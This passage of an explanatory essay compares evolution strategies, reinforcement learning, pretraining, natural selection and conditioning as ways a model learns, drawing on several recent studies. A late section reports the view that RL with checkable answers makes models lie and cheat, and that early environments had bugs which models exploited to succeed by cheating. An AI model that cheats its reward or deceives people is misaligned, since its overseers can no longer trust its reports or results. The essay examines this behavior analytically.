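*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used ES to fine-tune language models, although by the count above it should be hopeless for them. It tuned all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion, making only 30 altered copies per step. Each copy always chose its most probable token, so all the randomness was in the parameters. The procedure standardized the 30 rewards as GRPO does, multiplied each copy's ε by its standardized reward, and added the average, scaled by a learning rate, to θ. It stored only the random seeds, which it could use to regenerate every ε, and never ran backpropagation.

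On the number puzzle Countdown, ES beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models that Qiu and colleagues tested. It raised accuracy by 36.4 points on average, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better GRPO setting. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, went from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES and never got above 0.5% with the other methods. Qiu and colleagues suggest that when the original model hardly ever samples a correct answer, altering its parameters can produce a better model to start from.

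Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with two of these models on four tasks, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight cases. The two studies' Countdown accuracies, in percent, are:

| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
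| Llama 3.2 1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The results disagree mostly on GRPO, whose accuracy differs by 23 points on one model and 42 on the other. The ES results for Llama nearly match. Qiu and colleagues had searched for good GRPO settings for each model, so the difference may come from the software or the evaluation. The large advantage they found for ES doesn't look like a general property of the method.

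### A random walk with a slight drift

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain how ES can work with such noisy estimates. Most directions in parameter space hardly affect the task, so the rewards say almost nothing about them, and along these directions ES takes a random walk. A small consistent movement toward higher reward accumulates underneath. If the whole change were a random walk, its squared length after T steps would be

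α²dT/N,

where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters and N the number of copies.

Hoy and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tasks in turn, with 100 steps per task, α = 0.00075 and N = 30. The formula gives a change of length 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all of the movement was noise. GRPO reached similar accuracy with changes of length 1.0 and 1.8.

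The random walk may still damage other abilities. Over the four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. But on an instruction-following test, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues found a clearer loss when they kept training on Countdown after ES had stopped improving at about 200 steps. Accuracy on an older commonsense task kept falling, to about 10% below its peak.

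Abdi and colleagues blame the size of the parameter changes. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, disagree. In their experiments, the larger individual changes accounted for the gains on the task, the many small ones contributed little, and other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. (Both Abdi's and Hoy's teams used 200 training examples per task.)

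Ba and colleagues also compared the pass@k of ES and GRPO, using about the same amount of computation for each. GRPO had the larger average gain at pass@1, but ES did better at pass@16 and pass@32. After training on grade-school mathematics, GRPO models scored below their base model at both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Both methods used rewards from the same kind of answer checker, so a black-box reward doesn't by itself determine how much variety a model keeps after training.

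Their explanation starts from the differences among the copies. Suppose two copies solve a problem with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. If each makes one attempt, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If a single model with the average probability, 0.3, makes two attempts, that probability is 0.51. But ES merges the copies into one model after every step, and the merged model may not keep this advantage. Ba and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions, including that its success rates stay close to those of a mixture favoring the better copies.

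### Next-token prediction as a black box

These experiments used rewards that have no derivative. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) instead applies ES to pretraining, where the derivative is normally available.

EGGROLL makes very large populations practical. It alters each weight matrix by the product of a random column and a random row, as in a rank-1 adapter, instead of drawing a separate random number for every entry. Each copy needs far fewer random numbers, and the processor can run many copies together. Each alteration has rank 1, but the average over many copies can have a much higher rank. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that for a matrix 4,096 entries wide, restricting the alterations to rank 1 adds only about 0.1% to the variance, provided the score is close to linear near the current parameters.

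Sarkar and colleagues trained a small network from scratch to predict the next character of ordinary text. Its weights were 8-bit whole numbers, which can't change by the tiny amounts that gradient descent relies on. Each copy of the network read some text and returned its cross-entropy, which was the only feedback the update used. With 1,048,576 copies per step, the loss on new text fell to 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 8 for guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes. A population of two, comparable to MeZO, did much worse on the same data.

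A Transformer, the usual type of language model, reached 3.58 bits when trained by backpropagation with the same number of layers and batch size. This doesn't show that ES is better for pretraining, because the two networks had different designs, the Transformer used only a basic optimizer, and the largest ES run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. OpenAI had similarly found ES up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation at learning to recognize handwritten digits.

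The experiment shows that even pretraining can treat cross-entropy as a black box, as MeZO does in fine-tuning. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of scores, the average ES update approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows, if σ shrinks fast enough. On a smooth loss, ES therefore uses a million copies to estimate something close to the gradient that backpropagation computes in one pass.

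Chaubard and colleagues reduced the noise by dividing the network into parts. When parts share one score, each part's estimate also contains noise from the alterations to the others, just as a token's update contains noise from the rest of a rollout. They trained separate networks on different groups of documents, gave each network its own loss, and combined the predictions afterward. At 8.4 million parameters in total and about 150 GPU-hours, two half-size networks reached 2.54 bits per byte, compared with 2.89–3.04 for an undivided network and 3.19 for their version of EGGROLL. These figures aren't comparable with those of Sarkar and colleagues, who used different text. The training wasn't entirely black-box, because the output layer initially learned from the exact cross-entropy gradient.

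### The replicator equation

ES borrows its vocabulary from biology, but ordinary REINFORCE is mathematically close to a standard model of natural selection. The *replicator equation* divides a population into types. If p is a type's share of the population and w is its fitness, the rate at which it reproduces, then its share changes at the rate

p(w − mean w),

where the mean is over the whole population. Types that reproduce faster than average become more common.

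The average REINFORCE step on a logit has the same form. When the model samples a token that has probability p and reward r, that token's logit rises by r(1 − p), and every other logit falls by r times its own token's probability. Averaged over the tokens the model might sample, each logit changes by p(r − mean r), where p and r are its own token's probability and reward.

Let "cat", "dog" and "fish" be three types with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and let only "fish" have a fitness of 1, so that the mean is 0.1. The replicator equation gives rates of −0.07, −0.02 and +0.09, the same three numbers as the average REINFORCE step. But they describe changes in shares in one case and changes in logits in the other. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, work out how the shares change when REINFORCE moves the logits, and their formula gives the last column here:

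| Type | Share | Selection: share | REINFORCE: logit | REINFORCE: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.018 |
| dog | 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.005 |
| fish | 0.1 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.013 |

Under selection, "cat" and "dog" shrink by the same percentage because they are equally unfit. Under REINFORCE, "dog" becomes more common, and "fish" grows much more slowly than under selection because the softmax multiplies the change by the small probability of "fish" a second time.

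This second factor makes a large difference for rare types. Suppose there are two types, with fitness or reward 1 and 0, and the better one starts at a share of 0.001. With a step-size factor of 1, selection raises that share to one half in about 7 units of time, while REINFORCE acting directly on the logits takes about 506.

Hennes and colleagues show the practical effect in a coin-matching game. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner also has a third move that always loses. By the time the opponent switches, tails has become so improbable that the policy gradient is slow to raise its probability again. Hedge, an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation, adapts quickly. Their method removes the extra factor of p by moving each logit in proportion to r − mean r. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional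 Policies* (2026) notes that *natural gradient* ascent also recovers the replicator equation. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how far the parameters move.

### Populations, inheritance and objectives

OpenAI warns in its post that ES "has very little to do with biological evolution", and the differences go beyond the choice between shares and logits. In nature, many lineages live side by side, and each passes on its own traits. ES keeps its copies for a single step, then combines their results into one set of parameters and discards them. With standardized rewards, it also moves the parameters away from copies that scored below average, whereas an animal that leaves no offspring does not push other animals' young away from its traits.

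Inheritance also works differently in REINFORCE. In the replicator equation, a type grows only by copying itself, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero. Real populations get new types from mutation, which this version of the equation leaves out. A language model's responses all depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing a solution to one problem can change the model's answers to problems it hasn't yet tried.

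Finally, developers choose a reward before training, but nobody chooses fitness in nature. If each type's fitness is fixed, selection behaves like an optimizer and raises the average fitness at a rate equal to the variance of fitness, which is 0.09 in the three-type example. But fitness often depends on which other types are common. In a population that plays rock-paper-scissors, rock does well when scissors is common. As rock spreads, paper starts to do well. Hennes and colleagues plot the shares of the three strategies circling endlessly around an equal mixture. The average payoff stays at zero because every win is another player's loss.

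## Whether the distinction sorts kinds of learning better than the labels evolution and conditioning

The case for sorting kinds of learning by their feedback has four steps:

1. Natural selection and operant conditioning share a mechanism. Both try out variants and keep the ones that had good consequences.
2. RL fine-tuning uses this mechanism too. The model samples several responses, and the update makes the better-rewarded ones more probable.
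3. Pretraining doesn't use it. The model tries out no responses, because the text already contains the correct next token.
4. Any single label for all training by gradient descent, whether "evolution" or "conditioning", therefore hides a division within it.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who developed the theory of operant conditioning, compared it to natural selection. *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), a critique of both theories by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, goes further. It calls the two theories "virtually identical" and asks why the objections to Skinner's don't count against Darwin's too. One can accept the comparison without doubting Darwin's theory, because trial and selection could explain how species adapt even if they explain only part of how an animal learns.

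A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a 2023 blog post by Jacob Cannell, points out that reinforcement learning provides no "ground truth" about what the learner should have done instead, so the learner has to explore at random, whereas pretraining a language model involves no random exploration. The commenter adds that natural selection explores too, since a mutation starts in a few individuals and spreads only if it helps. This is nearly the whole argument, but the commenter uses it to show that natural selection counts as reinforcement learning, and doesn't object to using one label for all gradient training.

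### Dennett's tower

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out the link between evolution and conditioning in more detail. He arranged living things by how they arrive at good behavior, in what he called the "Tower of Generate and Test". Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, describes its four levels, which we can illustrate with a poisonous berry:

- *Darwinian creatures* adapt only by mutation and natural selection. Animals that happen to be born with a dislike of the berry survive, and the others die.
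- *Skinnerian creatures* also learn by trial and error during their lives. An animal eats the berry, falls ill and avoids it afterward.
- *Popperian creatures*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can try out an action in their heads. An animal that remembers a similar berry works out what might happen and leaves this one alone.
- *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use tools that others have made, above all language. A person reads a warning sign.

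At the lower levels, the source of variants and the test they face are easy to identify. Mutation generates Darwinian variants, and survival tests them. A Skinnerian animal generates actions, and their consequences test them. RL fine-tuning clearly resembles Skinnerian learning, with sampled responses in place of actions and a grader in place of consequences.

Pretraining is harder to place in Dennett's tower, which has no level for a learner that simply receives the right answer. The network doesn't generate a continuation and find out how well it works. If anything, pretraining resembles reading the sign, because people did the trying and testing and the network gets the written results. But Dennett's Gregorian creatures use language to think better, which describes what they can do rather than the rule that changes their brains.

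### Language models as Darwinian creatures

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, put language models on the lowest level. They are linguists, and their argument is about how children acquire language. Noam Chomsky held that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from examples alone, so part of the grammar must be innate. Some researchers reply that language models learn grammar without any of it being innate, so children could too. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro answer that training a language model is evolution at high speed rather than learning, so it can't show how a child acquires language.

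In their comparison, the population is the space of possible parameter settings, the environment is human text, the selection pressure is the need to predict that text, and each gradient step is "a small mutation". Some of this fits well. A trained network normally keeps the same parameters while people use it, much as a spider keeps the same web-building instincts. The amount of experience it learns from is also closer to a species' than to a child's. They estimate that a person would take about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text without stopping.

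The analogy between gradient descent and evolution is weakest on mutation. Mutations are random with respect to fitness, and natural selection keeps some and removes others. In gradient descent, the training procedure uses the error to calculate which way to change each parameter, then applies the change without testing it against any alternative.

Suppose we replaced one gradient step in Llama 3.1 405B with a random change of the same length, small enough for the loss to be nearly linear. Half of all such changes would raise the loss. The other half would lower it, but on average by only about one 800,000th as much as the gradient step. (For d parameters, the fraction is √(2/(πd)).)

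A good reply is that mutation and selection can follow the gradient on average, as evolution strategies do, so they may end up in a similar place to gradient descent. But they have to try out variants to get there, while gradient descent does not.

Gradient descent has randomness in the starting parameters and in the choice of text for each batch. But normally nothing selects among the results, and a step based on an unrepresentative batch stays in the parameters until later steps correct it. The one exception is that when the loss suddenly jumps, developers sometimes go back to a saved copy of the network and skip the batches that caused the jump.

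Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro define evolution as "blind variation and environmental selection operating over populations across generations". Pretraining usually trains one network, with no generations. They define learning as a gradual process that depends fully on outside exposure, "as in Skinnerian reinforcement". Pretraining fits this definition rather well, except that it lacks the reinforcement.

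Their comparison of time scales also overstates how many updates a model goes through. They write that it goes through billions, and through more generations of selection than the whole history of life. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed at least about 350,000 updates, and probably not many times more. Bacteria that divide once a day go through 350,000 generations in less than a thousand years.

Their conclusion about children may still be right, because it doesn't depend on what we call the training. They point out that the network's design favors some patterns over others before training begins, so a language model is not a blank slate either. And no child does 2,855 years of reading. Both facts weaken the inference from language models to children.

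The label "evolution" hides the difference between the stages of training. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reject the Skinnerian comparison because the model isn't an agent that receives rewards for its actions. This is true of pretraining but not of RL fine-tuning. They do mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, but treat it as a second layer of selection pressure and compare it to sexual selection. They therefore give both stages the same label, even though only RL fine-tuning tries out variants.

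Selective breeding is a closer comparison to RL fine-tuning than natural selection is, because a breeder, like a developer, decides what counts as success. But a breeder who wants dogs that sit on command only has to pick the dogs that sit, without knowing how their genes affect sitting. RL fine-tuning doesn't change the parameters at random, even though it tries out responses at random.

### The law of effect

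The other popular label, conditioning, comes from behaviorism, the school of psychology that explains what animals do by their history of stimuli and consequences. Under the *law of effect*, its central principle for operant conditioning, actions with good consequences become more frequent and those with bad consequences less frequent. Skinner's radical behaviorism applies the same principle to thoughts, which it treats as behavior inside the body.

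On a radical-behaviorist reading, gradient descent implements the law of effect. The prompt is the stimulus, the output is visible behavior, and the activity of the inner layers corresponds to thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of the stimulus for the next, just as one action in a trained sequence can set off another. A behaviorist can also answer the complaint that a network can only repeat its training text, because training builds up many small associations that a new prompt can combine in a way that occurs nowhere in the text.

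This reading is nearly exact for RL fine-tuning. REINFORCE makes a response more probable if its reward was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. The reading fails for pretraining, where the model doesn't do anything that could have consequences. If the training text continues "She fed the" with "fish", the update makes "fish" more probable even if the model has never written it, and makes "cat" less probable although "cat" has never led to anything bad.

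After one example, cross-entropy gives the direction in which to change every token's probability. The law of effect would not provide this even if, as a behaviorist could argue, the network's behavior is its whole list of probabilities and the loss is the consequence. The law would only make that list more or less likely to recur, so an animal that learned this way would have to try a second list and compare the two losses before it could improve. Some mathematical support for the behaviorist reading comes from the equivalence between supervised learning and a policy gradient with a reward of 1/p, but that equivalence describes an average over samples that pretraining never draws.

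The behaviorist would do better to give up the law of effect here, because another form of conditioning fits pretraining much more closely.

### Pavlovian conditioning

In operant conditioning, the animal gets food because of something it did, while in *Pavlovian conditioning* the food follows a signal whatever the animal does. Ivan Pavlov's dogs heard a sound before each meal, learned to expect food after it, and began to salivate at the sound.

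Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the standard model of this process in 1972. Let V be the strength with which a signal predicts food, and let λ be the actual outcome, 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't. After each trial, every signal that was present changes by

ΔV = α(λ − total V of the signals present),

where α is a learning rate. (The full model uses separate rates for the signal and the outcome.) With α = 0.2, a bell that starts at zero has a strength of 0.2 after one meal, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three. The changes get smaller because the meal is less and less of a surprise.

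The formula's total matters when there are several signals. Suppose a light already predicts food perfectly, with a strength of 1, and the dog then gets the light and a new bell together, followed by food. The error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the dog learns nothing about the bell, although food follows it every time. Leon Kamin had found this effect, called *blocking*, in rats in the 1960s.

The formula also implies that an animal's response to a signal can weaken even though food keeps following it. Suppose the light and the bell have each reached a strength of 1 in separate training, and then appear together before a single ordinary meal. The total prediction is 2 and the error is −1, so both strengths fall to 0.8. Experiments have found such a decline, which would be very odd if learning simply strengthened whatever came before something pleasant.

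The Rescorla–Wagner formula is a gradient step. The loss ½(λ − total V)² has a derivative of −(λ − total V) with respect to the strength of each signal, so a step against the gradient gives exactly the change above. It has the same form as the pretraining update at the logits, y − p, the observed outcome minus the prediction. Pavlovian conditioning thus falls on the same side as pretraining, and operant conditioning on the same side as RL fine-tuning:

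| Process | What varies at random | What the feedback shows |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | How well their carriers reproduced |
| Operant conditioning | Actions | What followed the action taken |
| RL fine-tuning | Responses | The reward for the response written |
| Pavlovian conditioning | Nothing | What followed the signal |
| Pretraining | Nothing | Which token came next |

"Conditioning" is therefore a poor label for either kind of training unless one specifies whether it is operant or classical. A pleasant outcome doesn't show which kind is involved, because the same food pellet can reward an animal for pressing a lever or serve as the correct answer when the animal learns to predict what follows a bell.

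The match has limits, partly because the model simplifies how real dogs learn. In the model, V falls to zero if the bell rings many times without food, but a real dog will often respond to the bell again after a rest. More importantly, a dog that learns to expect food doesn't learn to produce it, whereas a language model uses its predictions of the next token to write text.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, emphasizes this difference. He calls pretraining a "magical transmutation" of observations into behavior. When the next letter in the text is "a", the network becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. He argues that people have no such mechanism. Someone who hears another person speak learns to predict the sounds, but needs a reason to imitate them. Seeing someone on a skateboard may make you want one if you admire them, or put you off if you despise them. So pretraining corrects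 errors much as Pavlovian conditioning does, but nothing in animal learning turns predictions into actions so directly.

### What gradient descent and natural selection share

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best case for grouping evolution with gradient descent. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes both as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters" until the outward behavior meets some requirement. Backpropagation does calculate how each parameter affects the score, but it doesn't use any information about what the parameters are for. Neither cross-entropy nor a reward specifies how the network should arrive at its output, just as natural selection doesn't specify how an animal should come to want food.

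Training with a differentiable loss and training with a black-box reward both determine a network's inner workings only through its outputs. Sorting by feedback misses this similarity. One label for both may do no harm when the question is whether training determines those inner workings.

Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of the page on differences between natural selection and gradient descent. Natural selection has to fit everything it learns into a genome of 3 billion letters, or about 750 megabytes, which has to build a brain. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome. They also argue that natural selection gained only a handful of bits per generation in our ancestors, while gradient descent gets far more from each batch of tokens.

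The storage figures apply to all training of such a network, but the point about bits per step applies mainly to pretraining, because a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per rollout. RL fine-tuning thus resembles pretraining in where it stores what the network learns, but the amount of feedback it gets per step is much closer to that of natural selection. Part of the contrast Yudkowsky and Soares draw between gradient descent and evolution is therefore a contrast between a differentiable loss and a reward.

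### How far RL differs from supervised learning

In the discussion under *Evolution Solved Alignment*, a commenter who appears to be Cannell calls RL "just a slight variation" on supervised and unsupervised learning, because all three usually change continuous parameters by following a gradient. Evolutionary algorithms instead score many candidates in parallel, without working out which part of a candidate is responsible for its score. On this view, the important distinction is between evolution and everything that uses gradients.

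Distinguishing methods that use backpropagation from those that don't is useful for judging efficiency. REINFORCE and pretraining both use it, and evolution strategies are so inefficient with billions of parameters because they don't.

The point about missing ground truth was the reply to this remark. Cannell, if the attribution is right, then partly agreed, writing that the notion of reward is what distinguishes RL. The remaining disagreement was about evolution. Cannell's side held that a reward stands in for some more complicated goal, and that natural selection has no such stand-in because replicators simply replicate. The other commenter cited a textbook definition of reinforcement learning, the use of observed rewards to learn a good policy, and argued that natural selection fits it if a genome counts as a policy. As a counterexample to the idea that a reward is a stand-in, the commenter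 also gave AlphaZero, a game-playing program that was rewarded for winning, which was exactly what its developers wanted.

RL fine-tuning can accurately be grouped with either pretraining or natural selection, depending on the criterion. It resembles pretraining in that backpropagation reaches the parameters, and natural selection in that the feedback includes no derivative for alternatives that weren't tried. "Slight variation" describes the code fairly but is misleading about what the learner has to discover by trying outputs.

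Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, draws the same distinction and clearly prefers learning from consequences. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. In his view, animals learn to predict events and learn what to do by trial and error, never from examples of correct behavior. Pavlovian conditioning is consistent with this view, since the dog learns to predict an event and nobody shows it how to behave.

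Sutton also said that language models lack a ground truth, because nothing in their training shows whether what they say is right, whereas a reward defines what is right. This is compatible with the comment about RL, although the two sound opposed. The training text shows which token a writer chose but not whether the choice was good, while a reward shows how good a response was but not which response would have been better.

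### Selection among training runs

Developers select among pretraining runs, even though pretraining itself doesn't select among outputs. Before training a large model, they train many small ones with different learning rates, mixtures of text and network designs, and use the settings that worked best. This is black-box feedback. The final loss of a run has no derivative with respect to the number of layers, so developers have to try both 30 and 40 layers to find out which works better.

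The evolution label may fit best when applied to the development of technology. The commenter who appears to be Cannell compares that development to natural selection, and the training of one network to learning within an animal's lifetime. Successful designs spread between companies while failed ones disappear. The variation is less random than in biology, because engineers usually have reasons for what they try.

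*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* also considers this kind of search. It accepts that developers will often have to try many settings in an outer loop around the learning algorithm and keep the best. But it argues that this doesn't support the evolution analogy, because people still design most of the inner algorithm and can understand it.

The outer loop provides little information by the measure used earlier. Picking the best of 1,000 runs gives at most about 10 bits, roughly as much as ten tokens of ordinary text. But those bits can have large effects. In the distillation experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate, which developers typically choose by trial and error.

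Selection therefore helps shape a pretrained model, but the pretraining update is not itself selection. Similarly, natural selection shaped the brains of Pavlov's dogs, including whatever rule they used to learn about bells, but it would be odd to call a dog's learning about a bell evolution. The evolution label fits the outer loop, in which people compare finished runs, much better than the updates within a run.

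The same caution applies to the names of the training stages. When researchers pretrain a network with evolution strategies, they try out variants of it, even though the text contains the answers. In reinforcement pretraining, the model tries out different lines of reasoning. The third step of the argument holds for ordinary pretraining by backpropagation. The division depends on how a procedure uses its feedback rather than on the stage of training.

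### From the learning rule to the resulting mind

Even if the distinction sorts training procedures correctly, it might not sort the models they produce, because two networks could learn by different rules and end up behaving alike.

Byrnes thinks the difference carries over. He asks why a language model that does something skillful does it, and answers that it is 99% because a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with invented probabilities for a difficult proof:

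| Stage | Probability of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10^−50 |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After RL from human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After RL with checkable answers | 30% |

Counted in bits, pretraining contributes 156 of the 164, or 95%. This is close to his estimate, although the numbers are made up and the result depends largely on the choice of scale. Someone who needs the proof in one attempt would be most impressed by the last stage, because it raises the chance of success from 1% to 30%.

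Byrnes expects an AI that got its abilities from RL alone to be very different. He gives the example of watching Ahmed stand in line for ice cream. An observer learns that standing in line leads to ice cream, but will want to join the line only if they already want ice cream. A learner driven only by rewards would learn about the world from other people's behavior without taking it as a reason to behave the same way. He argues that such a learner would be kind only when kindness led to some other reward, unless its designers found a way to make kindness rewarding in itself, which he considers an unsolved problem.

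He applies a weaker version of this to language models. Pretraining on human text gives them mostly human-like habits, including decent ones. RL from human feedback selects for responses that look nice, whether or not the niceness would last if circumstances changed. RL with checkable answers selects for success by any means, and he expects it to make ruthless behavior more common. He supports this last claim partly with theory and partly with reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones. He also notes that early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by cheating. Some of the effect may therefore come from badly designed rewards rather than from rewards as such.

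Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the learning rule affects the resulting mind, but for a different reason. They suggest that natural selection made some people genuinely friendly because the genome had no room for complete instructions on how to fake it. A network trained by gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so even in our ancestors' environment it might never settle on the simpler solution of real friendliness. If this is right, the size of the network matters more than whether the feedback is a loss or a reward. But nobody has run the comparison, and they point out that biologists don't yet have a complete theory of how human friendliness evolved.

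Distillation is a problem for any simple link between learning rule and result. A model trained with cross-entropy can learn the habits that another model developed through rewards, as one did in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. An observer would have trouble telling from behavior alone which of the two models had received rewards.

Byrnes could reply that the behavior originally came from rewards and the second model only copied it. This seems right, but it changes the question from how a model learned to where its behavior was first discovered. That origin is getting harder to trace, because the web now contains a lot of text by models that went through RL. A network pretrained on that text has never received a reward, but some of the behavior it imitates exists only because other networks were rewarded.

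The effect of a learning rule also depends on the training that came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from scratch, saved copies along the way, and then trained the copies with RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL. RL began to work very early in pretraining, and often matched SFT followed by RL early on too. On harder problems, adding suitable text to the pretraining corpus helped more than making the model larger.

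When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to the pretrained copies, both pass@1 and pass@k rose substantially, so the models could solve a wider range of problems. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues had attributed to RL appeared only when SFT came first. SFT also lowered the models' general abilities, while RL left them unchanged. Yue and colleagues had compared public models whose earlier training they didn't control, which may explain part of the disagreement. The RL stage used a black-box reward whether or not SFT came first, but the resulting models differed in the range of problems they could solve.
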